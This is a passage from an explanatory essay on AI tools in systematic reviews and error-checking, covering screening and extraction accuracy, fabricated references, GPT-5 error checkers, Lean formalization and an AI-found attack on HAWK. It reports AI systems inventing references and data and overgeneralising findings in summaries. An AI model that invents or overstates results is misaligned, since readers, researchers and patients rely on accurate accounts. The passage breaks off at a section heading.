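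Suppose a search returns 5,000 records and 40 of them are eligible, about the same proportion as in a set of 25 recent Cochrane reviews. A screener with otto-SR's sensitivity (96.7%) and specificity (97.9%) would miss about 1.3 eligible studies on average and let through about 104 ineligible ones.

| Screener | Sensitivity | Specificity | Eligible studies lost (of 40) | Ineligible records let through |
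|---|---|---|---|---|
| otto-SR | 96.7% | 97.9% | 1.3 | 104 |
| Elicit, abstracts only | 96.9% | 92.5% | 1.2 | 372 |
| People in the otto-SR test | 81.7% | 98.1% | 7.3 | 94 |
| One person alone | 86.6% | – | 5.4 | – |
| Llama and Mistral, average prompt | 83.6% | 36.6% | 6.6 | 3,145 |

The human figure in the otto-SR test looks low. Cao describes the comparison as two people screening each record. If each person independently misses 13% of eligible studies, and the review keeps every study that either one selects, the pair should miss only about 2%. The people in the test were graduate-level researchers who had not written the original reviews. So otto-SR's lead over a careful pair of reviewers is probably much smaller than 15 points and may not exist.

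Losses also add up across steps. In tests by Tang and colleagues, Elicit's search found 95.0% of studies, its abstract screening kept 96.9% and its full-text screening kept 99.5%. If those rates held at each step, about 37 of the 40 studies would remain. Elicit would also leave reviewers more work than its published figures suggest. In the test, 15% of the abstracts were eligible, as were 70.1% of those Elicit kept. If only 40 in 5,000 abstracts were eligible, about 9% of those it kept would be.

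Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, were much more cautious, concluding that people still have to read every abstract. They repeated the searches for those 25 Cochrane reviews and had GPT-5 rank the 144,120 abstracts by how likely each was to be eligible. Reading only the top 15% would have found just 79.4% of the main reports of included studies. The lowest-ranked main report came after 89% of the abstracts, and the lowest-ranked secondary report, such as a protocol or interim finding, came after 96%.

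The results may differ from otto-SR's because the tasks differ. Sung and colleagues had GPT-5 rank a review's abstracts, up to 39,132 of them, while otto-SR decided whether to include each paper. The ranking study also used a severe standard, under which one badly ranked paper was enough for the tool to fail. People miss studies too, but a reader who stopped 15% of the way through the ranking would have missed about a fifth of the main reports, which is more than a single person screening alone misses.

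Results also depend on the prompt and the model. Llama and Mistral did better when the prompt included the review's selection criteria, and their sensitivity averaged 83.6%, with a standard deviation of about 17 points. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, from August 2026, Gemini 2.0 Flash kept between 90% and 100% of the eligible studies in each of five reviews, and Qwen 2.5 kept between 77% and 89%. A review team would not know in advance where its own topic would fall in such a range.

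### Extracting data and judging bias

Extraction accuracy is the share of items that match the reference answer. Otto-SR, which used OpenAI's o3-mini for extraction, got 93.1% of 4,495 data points right, compared with 79.7% for people. Elicit got 95.6% on 319 tasks, but those tasks covered methods, participants and treatments, not results, which are often harder to extract. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) reports an earlier study in which accuracy was 89% for people working alone and 91% for people helped by a model.

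An average accuracy says little about the damage, because one wrong number can dominate a meta-analysis. The usual formula weights each study's result $y_i$ by its precision:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{SE_i^2}$$

Here *SE* is the standard error, the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of participants. Suppose ten trials of 100 people each have a standard error of 1, so each has a tenth of the total weight. If a model mistakes one trial's standard error for its standard deviation, the software divides it by 10 again. The trial's weight then becomes 100 times as large, which gives it 92% of the new total. People make this mistake too. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis*, from July 2026, says that AI tools also leave out outcomes and invent numbers, and that such errors can pass unnoticed into the combined result.

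*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* compared otto-SR's risk-of-bias judgments with those people had settled on after resolving their disagreements. On a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement, otto-SR scored 0.98 on randomized trials, 0.95 on observational studies and 0.74 on studies of diagnostic tests. In an earlier test described in *PARIS* (2026), models matched experts on 84.5% to 89.5% of individual judgments about 30 trials. Expert judgments are an imperfect standard for risk of bias, since trained reviewers often disagree about how much a flaw matters.

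Ordinary statistical software does the final calculation, which combines numbers across studies, and there is no good reason to replace it. Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a vendor's summary of the main guidance for the field, lists this calculation among the tasks for which language models are not acceptable.

### Summaries that claim too much

Language models are more useful for describing findings, but also riskier. If a trial reports that a drug reduced pain in 200 adults with mild arthritis, a model might write "The drug reduces arthritis pain", which omits the population and presents one trial's result as a general truth.

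In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts to measure how often the models overgeneralised. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The odds that a summary contained a broad generalisation were nearly five times higher for models than for human writers, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. All ten are now out of date, so the rates may not hold for current models. Some of the overgeneralisations are also small. A specialist may read "reduces" as shorthand for "reduced in this trial", though a patient or a journalist probably won't.

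A summary can also rely on retracted papers. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Mike Thelwall and his colleagues had ChatGPT 4o-mini assess 217 retracted or otherwise discredited papers 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a paper's retraction or other problems. When they asked whether claims from the retracted papers were true, the model answered positively about two-thirds of the time. This was a small model working from memory. A review system could check each paper against a database of retractions without using a language model.

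The third distortion is a bias toward highly cited papers. Algaba and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 suggest references for passages in 166 machine-learning papers with the citations removed. The suggested papers that existed had a median of 1,326 more citations than the papers originally cited, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). Systematic reviews have some protection because they must include every study that meets their criteria, however obscure, but this bias can directly shape ordinary literature reviews, which have no such rule.

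There is some sign in published papers that language models favour well-known authors when they suggest references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined papers that cite nonexistent works, which suggests that a model supplied some of the references. The real references in those papers tended to be to more productive and more cited authors than the references in matched papers. But the researchers who wrote the papers with nonexistent references had fewer publications than average, and newcomers may cite well-known authors more even without a model.

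### References to works that do not exist

Language models sometimes invent references, with a plausible title and date and the names of real researchers. Two large audits in 2026 used opposite strategies to count how many of these references get into the literature.

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and colleagues, 2026), a letter in *The Lancet*, identified individual fake references. It covered 97.1 million references that carried an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical research, in 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. A program compared each reference with the record its identifier pointed to, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, set aside mismatches that were only formatting slips. The remaining mismatched references counted as fabricated if their titles appeared in none of four databases, including Google Scholar.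 The program flagged 4,046 references in 2,810 papers, and three people who checked a sample of 500 found it right 91% of the time.

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

Review articles had the highest rate of fabricated references, at 16.7 per 10,000 papers compared with 10.6 for other types, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). A fake reference matters more in a review than in an ordinary paper, since readers go to reviews to learn what the literature contains. Most of the affected papers had only one or two fake references, but in one surgical paper 18 of the 30 references checked were fake.

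Zhao and colleagues estimated how many references were invented, without identifying individual ones. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, which together cover most fields. Some real references always fail to match because of garbled titles or obscure sources, and that failure rate was stable until late 2022. The researchers counted only the increase above that rate as invented references. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts social science and law. If the trend continued to December, the four archives gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

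Estimates for biomedicine differ widely. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in late 2025. At about 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly 0.013% of references, a twentieth of the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central. Much of the gap probably arises because Topaz and colleagues left out the 23% of references without a PubMed number. An invented paper has no such number, so most fakes would have been in that group. Topaz and colleagues did not measure how many they missed. Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high if authors now cite more unindexed material than they did in 2022, since that would also raise the share of references that cannot be matched. The true rate is probably between the two, and it rose fast in both audits.

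Smaller counts at computing conferences show a similar pattern. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent, EMNLP 2025. ACL, the largest of the three, found references to non-existent work in more than 100 papers it had already accepted for 2026. Some conferences now reject papers for this. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that hand-checked fakes at one computing education conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

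Neither audit proves that a model invented any particular reference. Topaz and colleagues also suspect paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. But Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in fields and papers whose wording suggested heavier use of language models, so models are the most likely main cause.

Current tools for detecting invented or incorrect references raise many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five of them on 104 references, of which 33 were invented or seriously wrong. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 sound references but caught only 18 bad ones. An editor could use such a tool to decide which references to look up by hand, but not to reject a paper.

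### How an error spreads

A summary based on an earlier summary repeats its mistakes and cannot restore a qualification that the earlier one dropped. If each summary in a chain drops an important qualification 26% of the time, the low end of the range that Peters and Chin-Yee found for the three worst models, the chance that the qualification is gone after three summaries is 1 − 0.74³, or 59%. This assumes that nobody goes back to the original study, though a good systematic reviewer would.

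Invented references can survive peer review and reappear in other papers. In a set of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints, 85.3% of the unmatched references remained after journals had reviewed and published the papers. Zhao and colleagues also found a growing number of invented works that Google Scholar lists because other papers cite them. According to HealthDay, Maxim Topaz has said that other papers already cite some of the fake references from his audit. Some of these repeats may not have been copied, since a model could give two authors the same invented title independently. La Nacion's *Un estudio detectó autores “fantasmas” de IA en publicaciones académicas* (2026) describes a similar problem in bibliographic databases, where a preliminary study found 1,655 records crediting academic works to authors who appear not to exist.

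Journals rarely clean up. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remained uncorrected.

There is less evidence about wrong claims in summaries. None of these studies followed a wrong claim from one AI summary into later ones, so that kind of spread is still hypothetical. The worry that models will learn invented references from papers in their training data is reasonable but also hypothetical, and it is hard to test from outside because developers don't publish what they train on. Claims are also harder to check than references. Zhao and colleagues think the more common error is citing a real paper for a claim it doesn't support, and there is no reliable way to count those errors yet.

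### Faster updates and contradictions

One argument for using AI despite these errors is that people often take more than a year to complete a systematic review, and new trials keep appearing after it is finished. The AI system Otto-SR redid an entire issue of the Cochrane reviews, 12 reviews with 146,276 records, in two days. Cao estimates that the same work would take one person about 12 years. Otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, and typically excluded none by mistake. In the redone reviews, a treatment effect became statistically significant in two and lost significance in one.

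Those three changes matter because they might lead doctors to treat patients differently. They came after two people had checked every discrepancy, so the two days don't include all the work. Some of the 50 extra studies may be newer than the original searches, in which case the reviews needed updating but the first reviewers weren't careless. If Cochrane can use a model to learn within days that a review is out of date, people can spend their time on the reviews that need it.

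A model can also compare far more papers than a person can keep in mind. In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024), Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues ran their system, PaperQA2, on 93 biology papers to look for claims that other published papers contradict. It reported an average of 2.34 per paper, and experts agreed with 70% of those they checked, which implies about 1.6 real contradictions per paper. Few human reviewers would have found these. A contradiction doesn't show which paper is wrong, but it gives researchers a place to look, and an ordinary summary is more likely to leave it out.

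### What Cochrane and its partners allow

Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all produce systematic reviews, issued a joint *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (2025). It holds reviewers responsible for everything in their review, including the decision to use AI, and requires them to report any AI that makes or suggests judgments. Cochrane lets authors use an AI tool if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour of the review. *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools* (2026), by Cochrane's head of editorial policy, Ella Flemyng, includes advice on when not to use one.

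The four bodies support a set of recommendations called RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis). Its 2026 version sorts each combination of task and tool into one of five categories, which Cochrane reproduces:

- acceptable for use, with any limitations stated
- human verification required, which usually means that a person reads the whole output
- requires validation within the review, so the team must measure the tool's accuracy on its own material
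- exploratory and supplementary use
- not acceptable for use

A person must verify a model's draft of a protocol. AI search agents, including Elicit, are acceptable for getting a sense of the literature but not for the formal search, even though Tang and colleagues measured 95.0% recall. The third category suits screening well because accuracy varies so much between reviews.

Cochrane is also running its own trial, because developers have done much of the testing so far. It chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions. In 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews, teams compare the usual human method with partly and fully automated screening and extraction (Gartlehner, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*). The fully automated tasks run ten times in one day to check whether the tools give consistent results. Gartlehner discloses that one of his employers,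 RTI International, bought a stake in Nested Knowledge in 2024, and says he has no personal ties to either company.

The trial drops a screening tool if its sensitivity falls below 80%, or if the upper end of its 95% confidence interval falls below 95%. One ground for dropping an extraction tool is a major error rate above 3%. Cochrane based the limits partly on a survey of what people in the field expect. The screening rule is easier to pass when there are few eligible studies. A tool that found 36 of 40 would have an upper limit of about 96% and stay in, while one that found 360 of 400 would have an upper limit of about 93% and be dropped. Reviewers can therefore use a small review to identify a clearly bad tool, but not to confirm that a tool is good enough.

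Cochrane planned to have results in the latter part of 2026. Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues published the protocol, *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods*, in August 2026. It adds risk-of-bias judgments to the tasks being tested.

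## Checking papers after publication

Cochrane teams regularly update their reviews and can find their own mistakes when they do, but most published papers aren't rechecked this way. Language models make it much easier to search those papers for errors, and also to allege errors that don't exist. The evidence on searching comes from machine learning, mathematics and cryptography, and the evidence on false or careless allegations comes mostly from medicine.

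### How a correction normally happens

*Letter Mills* (Maier, 2026) describes the procedure at *Nature*. A critic must first send the authors a detailed account of the problem. If they don't reply within, say, two weeks, the critic can submit the objection anyway. An editor decides whether it deserves attention and asks the authors for a formal response. Objections that pass peer review appear as "Matters Arising", with a link from the original article. When a concern is serious, the editor can also ask for the original data and then publish a correction, an expression of concern or a retraction. Critics who don't want to go through a journal can post on PubPeer, a website for public comments on papers.

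All this takes months, and the critic gets little for it. Tracing an error properly can take as long as a small study and leads at best to a short comment in the journal. A hasty objection that gets past the editor counts for as much on a CV. Journals are also slow to act on errors that someone has already documented, such as the fabricated references in biomedical papers, nearly all of which remain uncorrected.

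### An AI checker run on 2,500 papers

*To Err Is Human* (December 2025), the largest search for errors of many kinds, found an average of 4.66 apparent mistakes per paper. One instance of OpenAI's GPT-5 read each paper and listed objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions between text and tables. A second instance checked the list, removed false alarms and marked mistakes as potentially substantive if they could change a result or mislead a typical reader. Both were told to ignore novelty, writing quality and choices of experimental design. The process cost less than $0.50 per paper.

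The papers were a random sample from ICLR, NeurIPS and the journal *TMLR*, spread evenly over the years.

| | Papers | Mistakes per paper, earliest year | Mistakes per paper, 2025 | Papers with a potentially substantive mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1,600 | 4.1 (2018) | 5.2 | 23.8% |
| NeurIPS | 500 | 3.8 (2021) | 5.9 | 30.8% |
| *TMLR* | 400 | 5.0 (2022–23) | 5.5 | 36.0% |

To measure precision, the researchers took 60 papers with at least one potentially substantive flag, checked all 316 flags in them by hand, and confirmed 263 (83.2%). They rated 86 of these as substantive and the checker rated 76, but only 62 were on both lists. To measure recall, they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker caught 60% of them on average. If both rates hold for the whole sample, a typical paper contains about 6.5 mistakes (4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60), most of them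 minor.

One of the confirmed flags concerned a theorem in an ICLR 2021 paper about neural networks that process graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links. According to the theorem, a network that meets certain conditions never gives two different graphs the same output. The checker objected that the proof relied on knowing which node each value came from, although the network pools all the values into one unordered collection. A human reviewer then found a counterexample:

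- One graph has two unlinked nodes with the values 0 and 2, and the other has two with the values 1 and 3.
- The network has one layer, which swaps 0 with 1 and swaps 2 with 3. The first graph's values become 1 and 3, and the second's become 0 and 2.
- The network pools the values from before and after the layer. For both graphs that gives 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the output is the same.

The theorem is false as stated, though about four reviewers had presumably approved it. In an ICLR 2020 paper, one invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results.

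The 83% precision is surprisingly high, because more than half of the flags in *To Err Is Human* were about mathematics, and Zubeldia and colleagues found that about two-thirds of AI reviewers' mathematical flags on unaltered machine-learning papers were false. The second GPT-5 pass, which was meant to remove false alarms, probably explains some of the difference. The 60 papers may also have contained more real errors than average, because the researchers chose them for having a substantive flag. The studies also used different judges. In *To Err Is Human* they were people who knew that an AI had raised the flag, while in the other study they were mostly language models. Precision on a random paper could well be lower than 83%.

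Many of the false flags came from converting the PDF to text. In one paper the conversion dropped a square root sign, and the checker flagged the formula. In another it lost the indentation of an algorithm, which changed the meaning of an "else". The checker also flagged a paper for using *Z* for a quantity that usually has a different symbol, although the paper defined *Z*.

The rise in mistakes over time is harder to interpret than the precision. NeurIPS began requiring appendices in the main PDF in 2024, which gives the checker more text to search, so the researchers repeated the analysis on the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper. The number of mistakes found still rose. But they measured precision on papers from all years together, and the checker may raise more false alarms about newer papers if their notation is denser.

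The checker also proposed 207 repairs for 240 confirmed mistakes. People judged 157 of the repairs correct, which is 76% of those proposed and 65% of the mistakes. An author who receives a correct repair with the complaint has much less work to do, though someone still has to get the journal or conference to change the paper.

### Errors in the proof of a famous theorem

In October 2026 a company used a proof assistant called Lean, software that can check a proof with certainty, to find errors in much older papers. Lean tests every logical step of a proof written in its own programming language. As Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains, proofs written for people skip the obvious steps, while Lean needs all of them. The hard part is rewriting the proof in Lean's language, which until recently took mathematicians years.

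Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, translated one of the longest proofs ever written into about 43 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The proof establishes the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and reversed, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem lists them all. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles, which fill roughly 15,000 pages.

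People had been finding mistakes in the proof of the classification of the finite simple groups for decades. Mathematicians announced its completion in 1983, but it had a gap, and repairing it took nine years and another paper of more than 1,000 pages, according to the mathematics magazine Plus. *Errata for The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* (Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues, 2022) is a hand-kept list of corrections to a series of books that sets out a revised proof, and it credits 18 readers by name for sending them in.

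Lean doesn't accept a false step, so Axiom's agents got stuck wherever the published argument was wrong. Most of the problems were typos, errors in tables or missing conditions. Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, who keeps a list of errors in published proofs, credits the project with counterexamples to more than 30 published claims (*Proof errors*). The worst problem was in the proof of a key step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The theorem is true, but its published proof was wrong (Cook 2026, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*), so the agents had to prove it another way. Axiom is consulting group theorists and publishing the full list of errata.

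If each of the 34 problems was in a different article, about 7% of the articles had a problem. That is far below the 24% to 36% of machine-learning papers with a potentially substantive flag. The comparison is rough because the two counts use different definitions and experts had been reading the older proof for decades. Axiom has since started a similar project for economics. According to Fortune, its first result concerns an assumption that nobody had formally examined, though it underlies much of information economics and US merger guidelines.

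A Lean check covers only what someone has translated into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow with the proof in the accompanying paper and found that they do not correspond. The theorem Lean checked still holds, but the check doesn't show that the paper's argument is sound. Formalization therefore corrects the literature only where the translators try to follow the published argument, as Axiom did. If Axiom's agents had looked for their own proof from the start, they could have confirmed the theorem without noticing any of the 34 problems.

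Many new proofs come without a Lean version. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). By 12 November OpenAI had retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

### The attack on HAWK

The other case concerns a claim about security. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message comes from its stated sender. Researchers at Leiden University and elsewhere designed it to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard, and the standards agency NIST actively looks for errors in its candidates. In December 2025, Liu's *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2* urged cryptographers to attack the schemes and look for mistakes in their specifications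 and security proofs. In May 2026, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round* announced that HAWK had advanced after 18 months of evaluation.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK found by a team of agents running the model Claude Mythos Preview. HAWK's secret key depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could attack the scheme, but nobody knew whether finding one was feasible. The agents found such a symmetry. One agent had dismissed the idea as infeasible, but another worked out how to use it. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher in charge, who was not an expert on lattices, mostly gave advice on organizing the work.

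The attack cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but their keys would have to be twice as long to provide the claimed security, which makes the scheme much less appealing.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), an outside cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement. Although the designers had already had weeks to evaluate the attack, the withdrawal was still very fast for science, where a disputed paper can stay in the literature for years.

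On the same day, Anthropic published a second attack, on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. It is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks on the weakened cipher, but an attacker would need about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so nobody can run it. This made it much harder to check than the first attack, because the only way to do so was to follow the reasoning. Claude found the attack in a week, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. They were not cryptographers, and specialists might have been quicker.

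### Why a trial or a survey is harder to check

Anyone who doubts the HAWK attack can generate a random key, run the attack and see whether it recovers that key. One success is practically conclusive, because such a key is almost impossible to guess. A Lean proof can similarly be checked using only the contents of its file.

A report of a clinical trial contains only a small part of what is needed to check the trial. In July 2025 Carlos Chaccour and his colleagues published a trial of ivermectin, a drug that kills mosquitoes when they bite treated people, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The trial had 28,932 eligible participants in 84 groups in coastal Kenya, and malaria infections were 26% lower in the ivermectin communities than in the others. A language model can check whether the 26% follows from the tables. With the data and code, an AI agent could rerun the analysis, which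 would also catch programming mistakes and undisclosed choices. Having these files makes a large difference, as it did for the auditors in Luo and colleagues' experiment. But no file shows whether the field workers tested the right children or recorded the results properly.

The remaining check is to repeat the trial, which is slow and expensive and may not give a clear answer. Researchers often design trials to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If the effect is real, a second trial of that kind still has a 20% chance of missing it, so a failed replication doesn't prove that the first result was wrong. *To Err Is Human* avoided this problem by looking only for errors that a reader can verify from the paper.

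Language models speed up the production of ideas and papers more than they speed up this kind of testing. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and surveyed more than 600 US and UK scientists. On average, the scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and they spent most of that time on more research. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu. They also reported that they spent substantial time verifying AI output and leaned towards safer questions. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to physical experiments and validation.

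These are scientists' own estimates, and many of the researchers work for Google, which sells the tools. The pattern is still plausible. Anthropic's team reports something similar in its cryptography work, where checking Claude's results took up most of the researchers' time over several months. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise names validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders. A backlog of untested hypotheses does no harm, but publishing unchecked results, or unchecked criticism of other people's results, can.

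### Letters to the editor

Shortly after the ivermectin trial appeared, the journal received a critical letter. It cited one paper as evidence that mosquitoes become resistant to ivermectin, and another as evidence that the drug doesn't control malaria. Chaccour had written both papers, and neither contained the finding cited, according to McGill University. The physician who wrote the letter had published no letters in 2024 and 84 in 2025, on 58 topics. Another writer published none one year and 234 the next.

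*Robot pen pals*, a November 2025 preprint by Chaccour, Arrondo and colleagues, looked for the same pattern in more than 730,000 letters listed in PubMed between 2005 and September 2025. It identified "prolific debutantes", people who suddenly began publishing many letters. According to Journal Metrics' summary of the figures, this group made up 3% of active letter writers from 2023 to 2025 and produced 22% of the letters, in 1,930 journals. On average, they therefore published about nine times as many letters per person as other letter writers.

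The 22% doesn't measure how many letters language models wrote, because any group chosen for writing a lot will account for a large share of the letters, and some of its members may write their own. The evidence that AI is responsible is mostly the timing and the range of topics, since few people know enough to criticise papers on 58 subjects in one year.

A letter can also be accurate but add nothing new. In 2025 the editors of *PRiMER*, a journal of medical education research, received a very critical letter about a recent paper that mostly repeated the limitations already listed in the paper. The letter's authors had stated that they used no AI tools, according to Medical Dialogues, but the editors concluded that a language model had written it.

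Maier is more worried about letters that look rigorous. In his scenario, a critic fills in a detail that the paper doesn't specify with an assumption, then has a model derive a serious-looking contradiction. Or the critic examines an old version of the code that the authors never used for the published results. The algebra can be correct and still have nothing to do with the study. Under *Nature*'s rules, the authors hear from the critic before any editor has looked at the objection, so they may have to reopen their analyses to answer a complaint the journal would have rejected. Maier calls people who do this in bulk "letter mills", by analogy with paper mills.

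The same could happen with flags from an honest error checker. The GPT-5 checker raised about 11,650 flags on its 2,500 papers, or 4.66 per paper, for less than $1,250. If its precision is 83% across these papers, about 2,000 of the flags were false. Sending every flag to the authors would cost almost nothing, but they would have to work out which ones were correct. Nearly all of them would receive at least one, since the checker flagged 99.2% of the papers. *To Err Is Human* recommends treating flags as possible mistakes until a person has verified them, and that seems the minimum to expect of anyone who publicly posts flags about a named author's work.

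### Reviews on PREreview

Open review sites face a similar problem with whole reviews. PREreview is a website where anyone can publish a review of a preprint, a paper posted before journal review. *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* (Sansing, 2026), dated 29 October, describes two kinds of behaviour that led the site to revise its rules. Some reviews appeared to come from a model, but the reviewer had not declared it. Other reviewers declared their use of AI properly but published many reviews very quickly.

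PREreview now requires reviewers to declare AI use if a model supplied ideas, structured the review, or cleaned up or translated all of their text. Occasional polishing of a few sentences needs no declaration, because the site doesn't want readers to judge people who write in a second language less favourably. Reviewers should never give a model a whole preprint and publish the output. A review with declared AI use now carries the label "AI-supported review" near the top, has a public-domain licence, and does not go on the reviewer's ORCID record, the online profile that many researchers use to list their work.

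Leaving declared AI reviews off ORCID removes the main reward for publishing them in bulk, which a label alone would not do. It also gives reviewers a reason to hide their use of AI, since an undeclared review still counts towards their record unless PREreview's staff catch it. PREreview treats non-disclosure as a breach of its code of conduct and investigates suspicious patterns, such as several long reviews with the same structure in a short time. Looking for these patterns is a better way to catch bulk reviewing than using a text detector, because it relies on the pace of publication and not on who chose the words. It will miss someone who publishes one undeclared AI review a month.

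## What journals and conferences allow, and whether the rules are kept

Journals and conferences have different rules. Some forbid reviewers to use a language model, some let them polish their own text with one, and some accept wider use if the reviewer discloses it. PREreview also accepts reviews written with AI if the reviewer declares it. A few journals and conferences run a model themselves and pass its comments to authors or editors. The journals below cover medicine, biology, astronomy and economics, but almost all the evidence on whether reviewers keep the rules comes from machine-learning conferences.

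### What reviewers may do

The *Science* journals' 2023 policy bans AI in reviewing because it "could breach the confidentiality of the manuscript", according to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers*. Renee Hoch, who heads publication ethics at PLOS, still listed *Science* as having a full ban in *The promise and perils of AI use in peer review* (2025). The ban applies to reviewers but not to the journals themselves. *First Editorial of 2026* (Phelan, 2026) reports that *Science* has worked with the company DataSeer to check whether its papers follow its policy on sharing data and code.

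Many publishers and conferences allow reviewers to use a language model only to polish their own reports. PLOS and Wiley let reviewers translate or edit their comments with a model, according to Hoch, and Taylor & Francis and the main language-processing conferences have similar rules. Elsevier's policy, updated in 2026, lets reviewers use AI to improve the language, clarity and structure of a report they wrote, and to search for general background (Panda 2026, *Using AI in peer review with confidence*). The tool must not keep, share or learn from what people enter. Reviewers must disclose any use beyond basic checks of spelling, grammar and punctuation.

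Elsevier also forbids reviewers to enter any of the manuscript's text, data, figures or findings into an AI tool, even a private one. Taken literally, this rules out much of the polishing that the policy otherwise allows. A useful review discusses the manuscript's findings, such as "the effect disappears in older patients", and a reviewer would have to remove these before asking a model to polish the wording. ICML's permissive policy avoids this problem by letting reviewers upload the whole paper to a tool that meets its privacy conditions.

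The American Astronomical Society allows more than either. AAS Journals' *Guidelines for Use of AI and LLMs in Manuscript Refereeing*, last modified on 9 September 2026, lets referees have a model review the source code that comes with a paper. Referees may also pass on a model's suggestions if they identify them as such. They must read the entire paper themselves, declare what they used AI for, and avoid any model that might be trained on what they upload. The guidelines also warn that a model may draw on an earlier version of the paper from the internet, so referees must check that its comments apply to the version under review.

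In economics, the American Economic Review requires reviewers to disclose any use of AI in their cover letter and to use only tools guaranteed not to train on the manuscript. In January 2026, ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations for medical journals. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers*, reviewers must follow the journal's policy or ask permission first, and should disclose any use. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* extends the confidentiality rule to editors and publishers, who should not upload a manuscript to a system that cannot assure confidentiality unless the authors explicitly agree.

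ICLR 2026 required reviewers to disclose their use of a model and take responsibility for whatever it wrote. Saha and colleagues class the conference with venues that allow models only for polishing, while Baumann and colleagues cite it as one that lets reviewers write reviews with them. Since specialists on reviewing policy disagree about what the rule allows, some of the conference's 18,054 reviewers probably did too.

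### When the journal runs the model

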